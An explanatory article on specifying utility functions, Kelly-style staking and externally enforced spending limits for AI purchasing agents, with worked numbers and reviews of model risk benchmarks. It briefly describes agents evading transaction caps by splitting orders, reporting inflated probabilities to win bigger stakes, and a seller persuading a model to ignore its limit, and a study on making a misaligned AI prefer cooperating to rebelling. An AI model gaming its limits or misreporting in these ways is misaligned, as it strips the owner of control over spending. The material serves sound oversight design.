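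An agent can evade a transaction cap by splitting a $5,000 purchase into ten orders of $500. It may do this without any intent to deceive, because ten small orders are the best plan it can find under the rule. A cap on total spending per period prevents this, but a daily cap that resets at midnight lets the agent spend two days' allowance within minutes. Capping the total over a rolling 24 hours prevents that too. The total should include spending by every agent that uses the principal's money.

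### Combining the two

The agent can use limits to decide which options are available and utility to rank them. For a single bet under log utility, expected log growth rises with the stake up to the Kelly stake, so if the cap is below the Kelly stake, the best permitted stake is the cap. With several bets and one shared cap, the agent should solve for all the stakes together, because cutting each by the same proportion may not give the best mix.

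The designer can also build a floor F into the utility function:

u = ln(W − F)

The agent then sizes its bets as if the money above the floor were all it had. With $10,000 and a floor of $7,000, it stakes 20% of $3,000 on the 60% coin, or $600. If its wealth falls to $7,500, it stakes $100. Its stakes shrink as it nears the floor, so it doesn't stop betting suddenly. As long as it can't lose more than it stakes, it never goes below the floor, even if its probabilities are wrong. It can still lose most of the $3,000 if they are wrong, so it still needs careful estimates.

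A softer option, which Ziemba and MacLean mention, is to set a target path for wealth and penalise the agent for falling below it. For transaction caps, the designer can send larger orders, such as the $1,001 order with an expected gain of $50,000, to a person for approval instead of refusing them. If the agent often reaches its caps, someone should check whether the caps are too low or the agent is overconfident in its probabilities.

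An agent might shrink its probabilities according to its record, choose the stake with the highest expected utility, then submit the order to a separate program that checks the hard limits. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies on trading with language models, lists drawdown controls, stop-loss limits and supervisory compliance checks among the tools for managing risk. Such controls give much weaker protection if the agent enforces them itself.

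There are several reasons to enforce the limit outside the agent's own reasoning. A faulty belief that makes a bad order look attractive can also make an exception to the limit look justified. If the limit is only an instruction to a language model, a seller may be able to persuade the model to ignore it. And when several agents share a budget, an agent can't enforce a limit on total spending if it doesn't see what the others have bought.

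The simplest safeguard is a separate account that holds only what the agent may spend, with no overdraft. For finer control, the payment system can hold the credentials and reject any order that breaks a limit. It should apply the limits to the amounts and counterparties in its own records, not to the agent's description of the deal. The agent shouldn't be able to raise the limit, open another account or sign contracts that bypass the check.

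## Whether AI agents follow the risk rule they are given

A designer who has chosen a utility function and limits still has to make the agent use them. If the agent is a language model, the designer can state the function in its instructions, train the model until its choices match the function, or write ordinary code that applies the function to the model's estimates of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The model itself decides how much to stake only under the first two methods.

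### Risk attitudes without a rule

A model that has no rule, or loses track of the one it has, acts on its existing attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured that attitude with certainty equivalents. They offered each model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated every offer 50 times. The sure amounts are whole numbers, so a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10 gets an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

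Among OpenAI's full-size models, the figure rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is risk-neutral. It rose less steadily among the smaller models (GPT-5.4 nano was at 7.06), but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutral. Mikaelson and her colleagues think that newer models are more likely to calculate expected values and choose the larger one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so even when the scenario involved legal or moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

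An agent with log utility and 10,000 tokens would value the same gamble at 9.995, so the test can't distinguish log utility from linear utility, and GPT-5.6's answer of 9.49 doesn't show that it would gamble away a budget. GPT-4.1's answer of 7.57 is the odd one, because an agent with log utility would give that answer only if it owned about 12 tokens. As with a human principal, only gambles over a large share of the budget would distinguish the two functions.

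The benchmark's gambles all have even odds, so they don't cover rare disasters either. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does when it acts as an agent.

Some models' answers depend on how the question is presented. Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, and by 0.95 depending on which option came first. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. One sentence of the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the measure counts variation, so its higher figures mean it is less stable. The 1.46-token shift is about 15% of the gamble's average value. At the same proportion, the layout of the question would change the model's valuation of a gamble worth $10,000 on average by about $1,460.

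### Stating the rule in the instructions

Instructions change how cautious a model is. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, told GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet to be risk-averse or risk-seeking in two business tasks. In one, the model sold items by auction and set a reserve price, below which it wouldn't sell. In the other, it ordered newspapers before knowing how many customers would come. The instructions shifted the models' behaviour predictably, but the models didn't reproduce the variety of human choices.

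A model told to be risk-averse can change its order in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose a shop can buy an item for $9 and sell it for $12, unsold stock is worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, as in the newspaper task. A risk-neutral shop should order 75. A shop with log utility should order about 55 if it has $1,000, but 75 if it belongs to a firm with $1 million. "Be risk-averse" doesn't specify which amount is right, so the instructions need to state the utility function and the current wealth, and the model then has to do the calculation.

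Profit is a poor measure of whether a model has followed its risk rule. In the auction task, models given no risk instruction set average reserve prices between 16 and 23, and human participants averaged 27. The reserve price that maximises expected profit is about 42 or 63, depending on which of the experiment's two distributions the bids come from. Yet earnings were similar, at 33.0 to 34.5 per round for the models and 32.8 for the people, because competition between bidders usually pushes the price above the reserve. An instruction could therefore change a seller's reserve price a lot with little effect on its earnings.

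In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), language models bid in auctions where the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is the best strategy in such an auction, whatever the others do and under any utility function that increases with money, so a more cautious bidder should bid the same amount. When the researchers asked four older models to consider the worst case for each bid, the models' written plans changed, but their bids didn't detectably improve.

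Prompts that asked models to form beliefs about opponents, or to plan through later rounds in a related school-matching task, made play worse overall. Laying out the payoff in each possible case roughly halved the errors. Simplifying the choice also reduced errors in most models. When models had only to say yes or no to staying in as the price rose, Gemma 3's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from $1.60 to $1.20. Stronger models already bid close to the true value, so they had little room to improve.

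This suggests that instructions for a spending agent should list the final wealth and probability for each outcome rather than make a general request to think carefully about risk. Zhu and colleagues also found that the models' bids improved more than their stated plans did. A designer who wants to know whether an agent follows ln W should therefore check its choices rather than its account of them.

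### A season of football betting

The auctions were short, and each decision stood more or less alone. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, set a much longer task. They gave each agent £220 and told it to maximise the long-term growth of its bankroll by betting on the 2023/24 English Premier League season, which had 120 matchdays. (They report the results as if each agent had started with £100,000.)

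The agents had match results since 1993, player statistics since 2008 and real bookmakers' odds. They could write and run programs, and they received new data after every matchday. They could bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The rules required at least one bet per matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny.

After each matchday, the agent's reward was

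ln(W_after / W_before)

where W is its bankroll. These rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth, so an agent that maximises its expected reward has log utility and should use Kelly stakes. Grady and colleagues evaluated existing models and didn't train them on this reward. Their results therefore show how far a stated goal gets a model.

Five models ran through the season five times each, at their highest reasoning settings.

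| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The most profitable run depended heavily on one bet of £8.64 at odds of 10, which returned £86.40. Each model had only five runs, all on a single season, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance. One GPT-5.4 run cost about $2,000, which helps explain the small number of runs. Newer models have since replaced several of the five, so the results describe the models available in early 2026.

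Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning. But in 9 of the 25 runs the agent bet without Kelly or any other principled rule, and in 7 it wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it. GPT-5.4 discussed the method at length, then staked flat shares of its bankroll, mostly between 4% and 8%. Opus 4.6 staked between 0.15 and 0.25 of the Kelly amount, although its own minimum bet of £2 to £5 often determined the stake.

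Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes in one run, but its commands to the computer kept failing and the function never ran. A garbled command then put £251, 98% of the agent's remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. In Gemini's only profitable run, the code calculated every stake from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the current balance, so the stakes didn't grow with the agent's winnings and wouldn't have shrunk with its losses.

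An agent that stakes a fixed share of its current balance, one bet at a time, never reaches exactly zero, so the bankrupt runs must have bet differently at some point. One used flat stakes of £10, another placed thirteen bets at once that added up to 38% of its bankroll, and a third overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its last bet.

The models were much better at obeying a prohibition on betting from memory. The matches had taken place before the models' training ended, so the instructions told them to bet only on the output of a systematic strategy, or face a ban and lose their bankroll. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Manchester City beating Burnley 3–0, but still used its statistical model. Grady and colleagues believe, based on the agents' reasoning and actions, that the models complied throughout.

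### Poor staking or no edge?

These agents wouldn't have made money by staking correctly if they had no edge over the bookmakers. The odds carried a margin of about 5.3%, meaning the break-even probabilities for a match's outcomes added up to about 105.3%. If the odds are otherwise accurate, each £1 staked returns 1/1.053, or about 95p, on average. A bet at even money then wins only about 47.5% of the time. The Kelly formula gives a stake of −5% for that bet, so the best stake under log utility is zero.

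The rules let an agent bet as little as a penny per matchday. An agent that did this and lost every bet would have finished with more than 99% of its money, so the margin made almost none of the losses in the table unavoidable.

An agent without an edge loses more when it stakes more of its bankroll. Over 200 even-money bets, each with a 47.5% chance of winning, its median loss is 21% if it stakes 2% of its bankroll each time and 87% if it stakes 10%.

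Grady and colleagues checked the agents' forecasts with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over many events. Lower is better. If there were no margin, a bettor who spread its whole bankroll over all the outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities would have a growth rate per match equal to the market's log loss minus its own. The margin takes off ln 1.053, or about 0.052. (A bettor who keeps some cash and bets only on the best opportunities can profit with a smaller advantage.)

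All five models had a higher log loss than the market on the bets they placed. The gap was 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi. The models with worse forecasts also lost more money. Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses and that poor risk management made them worse. That seems right for the average returns, but it doesn't explain the bankruptcies, which sensible stakes would have prevented even with bad forecasts.

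Both problems occurred in the first match of the season. Bookmakers offered odds of 8 on newly promoted Burnley to beat Manchester City, the champions, which implies a chance of about 12% after removing the bookmakers' margin. In one run, Opus 4.6's statistical model estimated the chance at 40.1%. The full Kelly stake for that estimate is 31.5% of the bankroll. The agent bet a quarter of that stake, £17, and lost it along with two smaller bets on the same match, for a total loss of £28.

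Quarter-Kelly was too weak a correction here. By the formula for fractional stakes, it equals the full Kelly stake for an agent that believes Burnley has a 19.4% chance, which is still far too high. The agent learned from the result and rebuilt its model to lean towards the bookmakers' odds. After falling to £135, its balance finished close to where it had started.

Promoted teams caused problems in 22 of the 25 runs. One of them, Luton, had no Premier League matches in the data. Tests on past seasons also gave false confidence. The most profitable Opus 4.6 run had reported a 9,858% return in its own testing, because the model had already seen the results it was supposed to predict. *Agentic Trading* gives a reason to be wary of such tests in financial trading too. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues classed as full trading experiments, only 47 reported explicit transaction costs, which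 reduce a trader's edge as a bookmaker's margin does.

An agent can discover that it has no edge before losing much. One GPT-5.4 run compared its log loss of 0.974 with the market's 0.971, concluded that it couldn't beat the odds, and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays. Betting so little is close to what log utility requires of an agent with no edge.

It isn't clear that anyone could have reliably made money on these odds. A person with two years' experience with football models spent a week building a strategy, which placed 39 bets and made a profit of 5.1%. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, according to its own probabilities. A machine-learning researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A standard statistical model from 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five language models.

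More specific instructions seemed to help. Experts from quantitative betting funds wrote a 52-point checklist for judging strategies, with points for fractional Kelly stakes and for handling promoted teams. Opus 4.6 normally scored 26.5% on it. When the agent could read the checklist in advance, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss fell from 11.2% to 0.7%. However, this was over only three runs, and the agent still didn't follow the whole checklist. Giving it more than 30 research papers on forecasting and betting didn't improve its results.

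### The reward at zero

If an agent loses everything, the reward formula gives ln 0, or minus infinity. Grady and colleagues don't specify a finite value to use instead. The omission doesn't affect their comparison of returns, but a developer who trained a model on the reward would have to choose a value.

One option is to treat an empty bankroll as a penny. Going from £220 to nothing then gives a total reward of ln(0.01/220), or about −10.0. Losing half the bankroll gives −0.69, so losing everything carries the same penalty as halving the bankroll about 14 times.

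If a programmer skipped the undefined reward, an agent that fell to £110 and then lost everything on one bet would have a total of −0.69, the same as an agent that stopped at £110. The model would learn that losing its last £110 carries no penalty. This is limited liability again, and a designer can avoid it by using one of the repaired utility curves to give a zero balance a definite value.

### Training the rule into the model

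Training could make the right attitude to risk a habit, so that the model doesn't have to remember an instruction hundreds of steps later. But the habit has to carry over to situations that the training didn't include. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with extreme stakes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They wanted to make a misaligned AI prefer cooperating to rebelling, which is also the argument for giving an AI CARA utility over its own money. Developers can only feasibly train on small gambles, while the choice between cooperating and rebelling would involve enormous ones.

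Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, and then tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. Its caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude.

| Method | How often the model chose "Cooperate" at enormous stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (learning to reproduce example answers) | About 70% |
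| A method called tie training | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) | 39% |

The method raised the model's rate of correct choices from 2% to about 70%. If its errors were independent, it would get ten such decisions right in a row only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta.

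The researchers also trained a separate model to score reasoning about risk. In 99.6% of comparisons, it rated suitably cautious reasoning above reasoning that was risk-neutral or too cautious. A model like this might help review an agent's decisions, though rating a written argument is a different task from making the choice.

An agent that manages a budget needs much less extrapolation. $1 million is only 100 times $10,000, and a trainer can include both in the examples. Each example has to state the principal's current wealth, and that figure has to vary. If every example has a budget of $10,000, a model can get them all right by staking $2,000 on the 60% coin without learning that the stake should depend on wealth.

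Rewarding the model for how its bets turn out is a slow way to teach it to follow a risk rule. On the 60% coin, average log growth per toss is only about 0.005 higher at the Kelly stake than at half of it. Results vary so much from toss to toss that, with both stakes bet on the same tosses, the gap takes about 1,550 tosses to reach two standard errors.

Rare losses are even harder to learn. If a contract has a 0.1% chance of disaster, a model that takes it 1,000 times in training has a 37% chance of never encountering the disaster, in which case it would learn that the contract is safe.

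A trainer who knows the probabilities can do better by rewarding the model with the expected utility of its decision instead of the utility of one random outcome. The Kelly stake then always scores higher than half the Kelly stake, and the reward always fully accounts for a 0.1% chance of disaster. This method works for constructed gambles but not for football matches, whose true probabilities nobody knows, so a model trained this way still has to learn forecasting from real results.

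### Computing the decision in code

The seven runs with unused Kelly code show that an agent able to write or call the right function may still not use it, so that function must be the agent's only way to spend. In the football benchmark, the betting tool accepted any stake up to the entire bankroll. A safer tool would take only a match, an outcome and a probability from the agent, then look up the odds and the current balance and calculate the stake itself. With quarter-Kelly stakes, it could never put more than 25% of the bankroll on a single bet, even if the agent entered a probability of 100%.

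Grady and colleagues didn't test a tool like this, but their account of what went wrong suggests which failures it would have prevented.

| What happened | Would the tool have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| A garbled command staked 98% of the bankroll | Yes |
| The agent discussed Kelly stakes, then used flat ones | Yes |
| The code used a fixed £200 instead of the current balance | Yes |
| The agent accepted bets with an expected loss of up to 10% | Yes, since their Kelly stake is zero |
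| The agent placed thirteen bets at once | Only if the tool sized them together |
| The statistical model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance | No |
| The agent announced that the season was over while it was still running | No |

The tool would be only as reliable as the probabilities it received, and an agent can get a bigger stake by reporting a higher probability. The code should therefore correct each estimate based on how accurate the agent's past estimates were.

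The code can also combine the agent's estimate with the market's. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, did this to reduce bias in his own model. If the code gave the agent's 40.1% for Burnley a weight of 10% and the bookmakers' 11.8% a weight of 90%, the combined estimate would be 14.6%, and the quarter-Kelly stake would fall from £17 to about £1.34. The code could also hold back any bet that appears implausibly profitable and refer it to a person. At 40.1%, the Burnley bet had an expected profit of 221%, which is far more likely to result from a faulty model than from a bookmaker's mistake.

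Many purchases have no market price for their risk. If an agent is hiring a translator, the code needs the value of a good translation and the chance of a bad one, and the agent may have to estimate both. A principal can set some of these values in advance, but for unusual purchases the calculation will look more precise than it is. Spending caps and human approval matter more in those cases.

Computing stakes in code also makes it easier to replace the model. A developer who had tuned instructions to GPT-4.1's caution would have had to retune them for GPT-5.1, whose certainty equivalent for the same gamble was 23% higher. A function that computes stakes returns the same stake for the same inputs whichever model supplies them, so the developer has to retest only the new model's estimates.

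## A complete specification worked through with numbers

A small fictional firm has net assets of $60,000. It gives an agent $10,000 of that to spend on advertising and computing, along with a $5,000 credit line. Every figure below without a named source was calculated for this example.

### Wealth base and purchases

The wealth base W is the firm's whole $60,000, because the firm keeps every gain and bears every loss. The credit line adds nothing to W, since borrowing $5,000 raises cash and debt by the same amount. The designer leaves out the owner's $140,000 of personal savings at her request.

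If the agent wasted its entire budget and credit line, the firm would still have $45,000. The agent therefore needs utilities for very low wealth only in case the firm loses its other money or the agent signs a contract with a large penalty.

The value of each purchase, v, goes inside the utility function. For advertising, v is the profit on extra sales rather than the revenue, so a $1,000 campaign that brings in $2,500 of sales at a 40% margin only breaks even. For computing, v is what the firm would pay an outside contractor for the finished job. Unspent cash counts at face value because it goes back to the firm. Prepaid computing credits count as zero on the day they expire.

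Running short of money can itself be costly, for example if suppliers stop giving credit. In *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, Bickel (2006) subtracts the probability of financial distress times its cost from a firm's expected value. He finds that this justifies relatively little risk aversion for large companies. The same method applies to a small private firm, although his numbers may not. If an empty account would cost this firm $3,000 in lost discounts, the designer subtracts $3,000 from every outcome in which the account runs out.

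### The curve and its two ends

The owner reinvests the firm's profits, so the designer starts with ln W. To check this choice with her, the designer can use a quick test that Smith describes, finding the sum r at which she is indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of gaining r or losing half of r. That sum is approximately her risk tolerance, and under log utility it equals W exactly. If ln W fits her preferences, she should therefore be indifferent between keeping the firm's $60,000 and taking an even chance of ending up with $120,000 or $30,000.

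Rules of thumb would make the agent far more cautious. One sets a company's risk tolerance at a fifth of its market value, which is $12,000 if this firm would sell for its net assets. Another sets it at a quarter of a unit's annual budget, which is $2,500 if the agent's $10,000 has to last a year. Bickel applied both rules to ExxonMobil's 2005 accounts and got $70.4 billion and $241 million, respectively. Because the two rules can differ by a factor of nearly 300, the owner's answer is a better guide.

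The quadratic repair replaces the logarithm below a threshold m of $5,000, roughly the firm's monthly wages and rent. The choice of m sets both the wealth at which risk aversion peaks and how heavily debt counts. A designer who wants to set these separately can use a SAHARA function. *PSAHARA Utility Family* (2024) emphasises the parameter that moves this function's peak in risk aversion to any chosen level of wealth.

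Above a cap M of $600,000, ten times the firm's wealth, utility keeps rising but levels off. A flat cap would be simpler. *Risk Limited Asset Allocation with a Budget Threshold Utility Function* (2025) studies a function that is linear up to a threshold and flat above it, and reports the objection that it assigns no value to extra gains, even though the investor could use them in the next period.

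### Correcting the estimates

Advertising estimates need a large correction. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments with US retailers and brokerages. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Only three of the experiments could distinguish a return of zero from a return of 50%, according to a World Bank blog post.

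At the usual 95% level, an interval that wide means a standard error of about 25 points. Assume that the true returns on the firm's campaigns vary around break-even with a standard deviation of 15 points. If both distributions are normal, the right weight on a measured return is

15² / (15² + 25²) ≈ 0.26

The designer rounds this to 0.25, so the agent treats a measured return of 40% as 10%. Computing jobs have known prices and a record of past failures, so their weight is 0.9. These weights are guesses until the firm has enough results of its own.

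For a purchase that either works or fails, the agent replaces p, its estimated probability of success, with q + c·(p − q), where q is the break-even probability and c is the weight on the agent's estimate. Fractional Kelly staking uses the same adjustment.

An advertisement that costs $500 and earns $800 if it works has a break-even probability of 62.5%. If the agent estimates 80%, the correction lowers the estimate to 66.9% and the expected profit from $140 to $35. The correction never turns an expected profit into an expected loss, however wrong the estimate is, so the agent also needs hard limits.

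### Hard limits

| What the limit covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Worst-case loss on one order | $1,000 |
| Worst-case loss on all open orders that share a cause | $2,000 |
| Advertising in any 30 days | $1,500 |
| Computing in any 30 days | $1,000 |
| Borrowing | Nothing without the owner's approval |

Orders that break a limit go to the owner. The agent reserves an order's worst-case loss in a shared ledger before it pays. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested the value of a shared ledger in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company's limit on total exposure was $250,000. When a single price alert prompted them all to buy, every order passed its own check, yet total exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

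A breaker that halted the agents after losses reached the limit worked poorly, because the purchases could no longer be reversed. Exposure rose to 2.2 times the limit when the breaker's information was 50 time steps old. A ledger that reserved an estimated loss before each payment prevented every overrun in 300 runs, but it let through only 14% of the orders in the rush. Mohammadi warns that actual losses can still exceed the limit if the estimates are too low or ignore correlations. This firm reserves the full worst case, which is cruder but safer.

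According to Google's *About spending limits*, most advertising campaigns can cost up to twice their average daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* adds that advertisers can't opt out. To stay below $1,500 a month, the agent's daily budgets must total no more than $49 across all campaigns, and it could still spend $98 in a day.

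For computing, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses new use of a service once estimated costs reach a set amount. The pause isn't instantaneous, customers pay for any overrun, and stored data and running machines continue to cost money. A cap of $800 leaves some room for these charges below the $1,000 limit. Lifting the cap without raising the budget switches it off for the rest of the month, so the agent shouldn't have permission to lift it.

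A budget alert is weaker still. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, updates its budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. A job that runs at $40 an hour could cost $480 in a 12-hour gap between updates.

### The result

For final wealth x, with m = $5,000 and M = $600,000, the utility function is

u(x) = ln m + (x − m)/m − (x − m)²/(2m²) if x < m

u(x) = ln x if m ≤ x ≤ M

u(x) = ln M + 1 − M/x if x > M

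The agent handles each order as follows:

```
read W from the firm's accounts
reserve the order's worst-case loss in the shared ledger
if any hard limit would break:
    release the reservation and ask the owner
else:
    correct the order's probabilities
    U0 = average of u(W + results of open orders)
    U1 = average of u(W + results of open orders + this order)
    if U1 > U0: pay
    else: release the reservation
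```

One of Bernoulli's examples is a good first test of the code. As *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility* recounts, someone with savings of 100 ducats who bets 50 of them on a fair coin has a certainty equivalent of 86.60 ducats. For this firm, the corresponding bet is $30,000, and the code should return a certainty equivalent of $51,962.

### Six decisions, four functions

The test compares this specification with a linear function, plain ln W, and CARA with α = 1/60,000, which matches the logarithm's absolute risk aversion at $60,000. All four use the firm's wealth and the same corrected probabilities, and none applies the hard limits.

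- Routine job: the agent pays $300 for computing that has an 80% chance of producing a result worth $450, and otherwise produces nothing.
- Trade fair: a $9,000 advertising campaign has an even chance of earning $19,000 or nothing.
- Storage contract: a cheaper provider saves the firm $350, but there is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a data leak that costs $63,000 and leaves the firm $3,000 in debt.
- Start-up stake: for $250, the firm gets a 1 in 1,000 chance of $50 million.
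- Gamble in debt: the firm has lost its other money and owes $3,000. It can take an even chance of gaining $2,200 or losing $2,000.
- Batch: 40 advertisements each gain $220 or lose $200 with equal chances, and all depend on whether the same product trend continues.

The table gives each option's certainty equivalent as a change from the firm's current wealth. The agent accepts if the figure is positive.

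| Decision | Linear | Plain log | Repaired log | CARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine job | +$60, accept | +$60, accept | +$60, accept | +$60, accept |
| Trade fair | +$500, accept | −$251, refuse | −$251, refuse | −$249, refuse |
| Storage contract | +$318, accept | Undefined at −$3,000 | +$188, accept | +$294, accept |
| Start-up stake | +$49,750, accept | +$154, accept | −$53, refuse | −$190, refuse |
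| Gamble in debt | +$100, accept | Undefined | −$70, refuse | +$63, accept |
| Batch | +$400, accept | −$187, refuse | −$187, refuse | −$186, refuse |

The routine job puts half a percent of the firm's wealth at risk, so the risk premium is only 27 cents and all four functions lead to the same decision. The trade fair campaign puts 15% of wealth at risk, and the risk premium is about $750. This exceeds the expected gain of $500, so the agent accepts the campaign only under the linear function.

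Plain log is undefined for the debt in the storage contract, so a program using it would either stop with an error or refuse the contract. Under the repaired log, the risk lowers the contract's value by about $130 beyond the risk's average cost, but the contract is still worthwhile. *Machine Learning Markets* (2011) includes a linear function that drops to minus infinity at zero wealth. An agent using that function would refuse the storage contract but still accept the trade fair campaign.

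The functions value the start-up stake differently because they differ in how much utility a huge prize can add. The agent would pay at most about $403 for this 1 in 1,000 chance under plain log, $197 under the repaired log and $60 under CARA. CARA gives the lowest price because it levels off earliest. Under the linear function, the agent would pay up to $50,000, which is most of the firm's wealth.

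CARA has the same absolute risk aversion in debt as at $60,000. Its risk premium is $37, so the gamble still looks profitable. The repaired log has an absolute risk aversion of 1/13,000 at this point, more than four times that of CARA, and its risk premium is $170.

Some utility functions for debt would make the agent much more willing to take risks. *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014) proposes one to describe how people feel about debt, in which disutility grows with the logarithm of the amount owed. The gamble would leave the firm owing $800 or $5,000. An agent with that function would consider this as bad as owing the geometric mean, $2,000, for certain, so it would value the gamble at $1,000, ten times its average gain.

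Under log utility, each advertisement in the batch is worth about $9.63 on its own, so an agent that evaluated them one at a time would buy all 40. If the agent included its open orders in the calculation, it would buy only 14, worth about $68 in total.

The hard limits change several of these results. The agent must ask the owner about the trade fair, the storage contract and the gamble in debt, and can attach its certainty equivalent for each as a recommendation. If the firm has bought no other advertising in the past 30 days, the $1,500 advertising limit caps the batch at seven advertisements. Those seven are worth about $52, which is $16 less than the 14 the agent would otherwise buy.

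### Which choices depend on the settings

The next table changes one setting of the repaired log at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Changed setting | Choices that change |
|---|---|
| Wealth base of $10,000, the agent's budget | Refuses the storage contract (−$54) |
| Wealth base of $200,000, including the owner's savings | Accepts the trade fair (+$275), start-up stake (+$167), gamble in debt (+$84) and batch (+$224) |
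| m = $1,000 | Refuses the storage contract (−$134) |
| m = $20,000 | Accepts the gamble in debt (+$49) |
| M = $120,000 | None |
| M = $6 million | Accepts the start-up stake (+$79) |

The wealth base matters most. Including the owner's savings reverses four of the six choices. Two of these reverse well below $200,000, with the agent accepting the batch at any wealth above $88,000 and the trade fair at any wealth above $90,000. The designer should therefore spend more time on whether the owner would use her savings to cover the firm's losses than on the exact shape of the curve.

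Lowering the threshold m makes the agent more averse to debt, because the logarithm falls further before the quadratic replaces it, and the quadratic is then steeper. The agent rejects the storage contract if m is below about $1,430 and accepts the gamble in debt if m is above $9,550. Any m between those figures gives the same six choices.

M changes only the decision about the start-up stake, which the agent accepts when M is above about $1.5 million. An owner who would put a large fortune to good use could reasonably set M that high. The agent accepts the routine job under every setting in the table.

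### Warning signs in use

A program outside the model should use the payment records to watch for trouble. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could predict how much more they would have to spend and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at their tasks weren't necessarily better at this, and the correlation between the two abilities was only about 0.35.

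The records can also show which utility function the agent is following. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) groups a model's decisions to accept or decline contracts by its wealth at the time, then estimates its utility function and absolute risk aversion from them. For this firm, the estimated risk aversion should be near 1/60,000 now and should double if wealth falls to $30,000. If the estimate stays the same after such a fall, the agent is probably using an outdated figure for W.

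If the agent refuses all spending, the code usually subtracts the price but never adds v. The designer can check this by offering the agent a result certain to be worth $200 for $100. If it accepts that but refuses every contract with a remote chance of disaster, some part of the code is still using plain ln W. If it sends every order to the owner, cancelled orders may still have reservations in the ledger, and the designer should make old reservations expire.

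If the agent hoards credits before a deadline, it is probably valuing them at face value on the day they expire. If it also bids less for the same result as its budget shrinks, the code is applying the logarithm to the budget instead of the firm's wealth.

**If the agent takes larger gambles as money runs out**, some part of the code has stopped counting losses, which has the same effect as limited liability. Say the firm is down to $1,000 and can take an even chance of gaining $3,000 or losing $5,000. Under the repaired log, this gamble is worth −$1,770. If the code treats every debt as zero wealth, the value becomes +$754 and the agent accepts. If the stakes stay constant in dollars and grow only as a share of wealth, the agent is probably using CARA or an old value of W instead.

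**Choices that flip on a trivial change in the leftover sum** suggest an unrepaired logarithm, or a floor of a cent or so that someone added to stop errors. If a 1 in 2,000 disaster would leave the firm with 50 cents instead of $50, plain log lowers the value of the deal by about $138, while the repaired log lowers it by 59 cents. A hard limit can also reverse a decision over a one-dollar difference, so the designer should check the limits before changing the curve.
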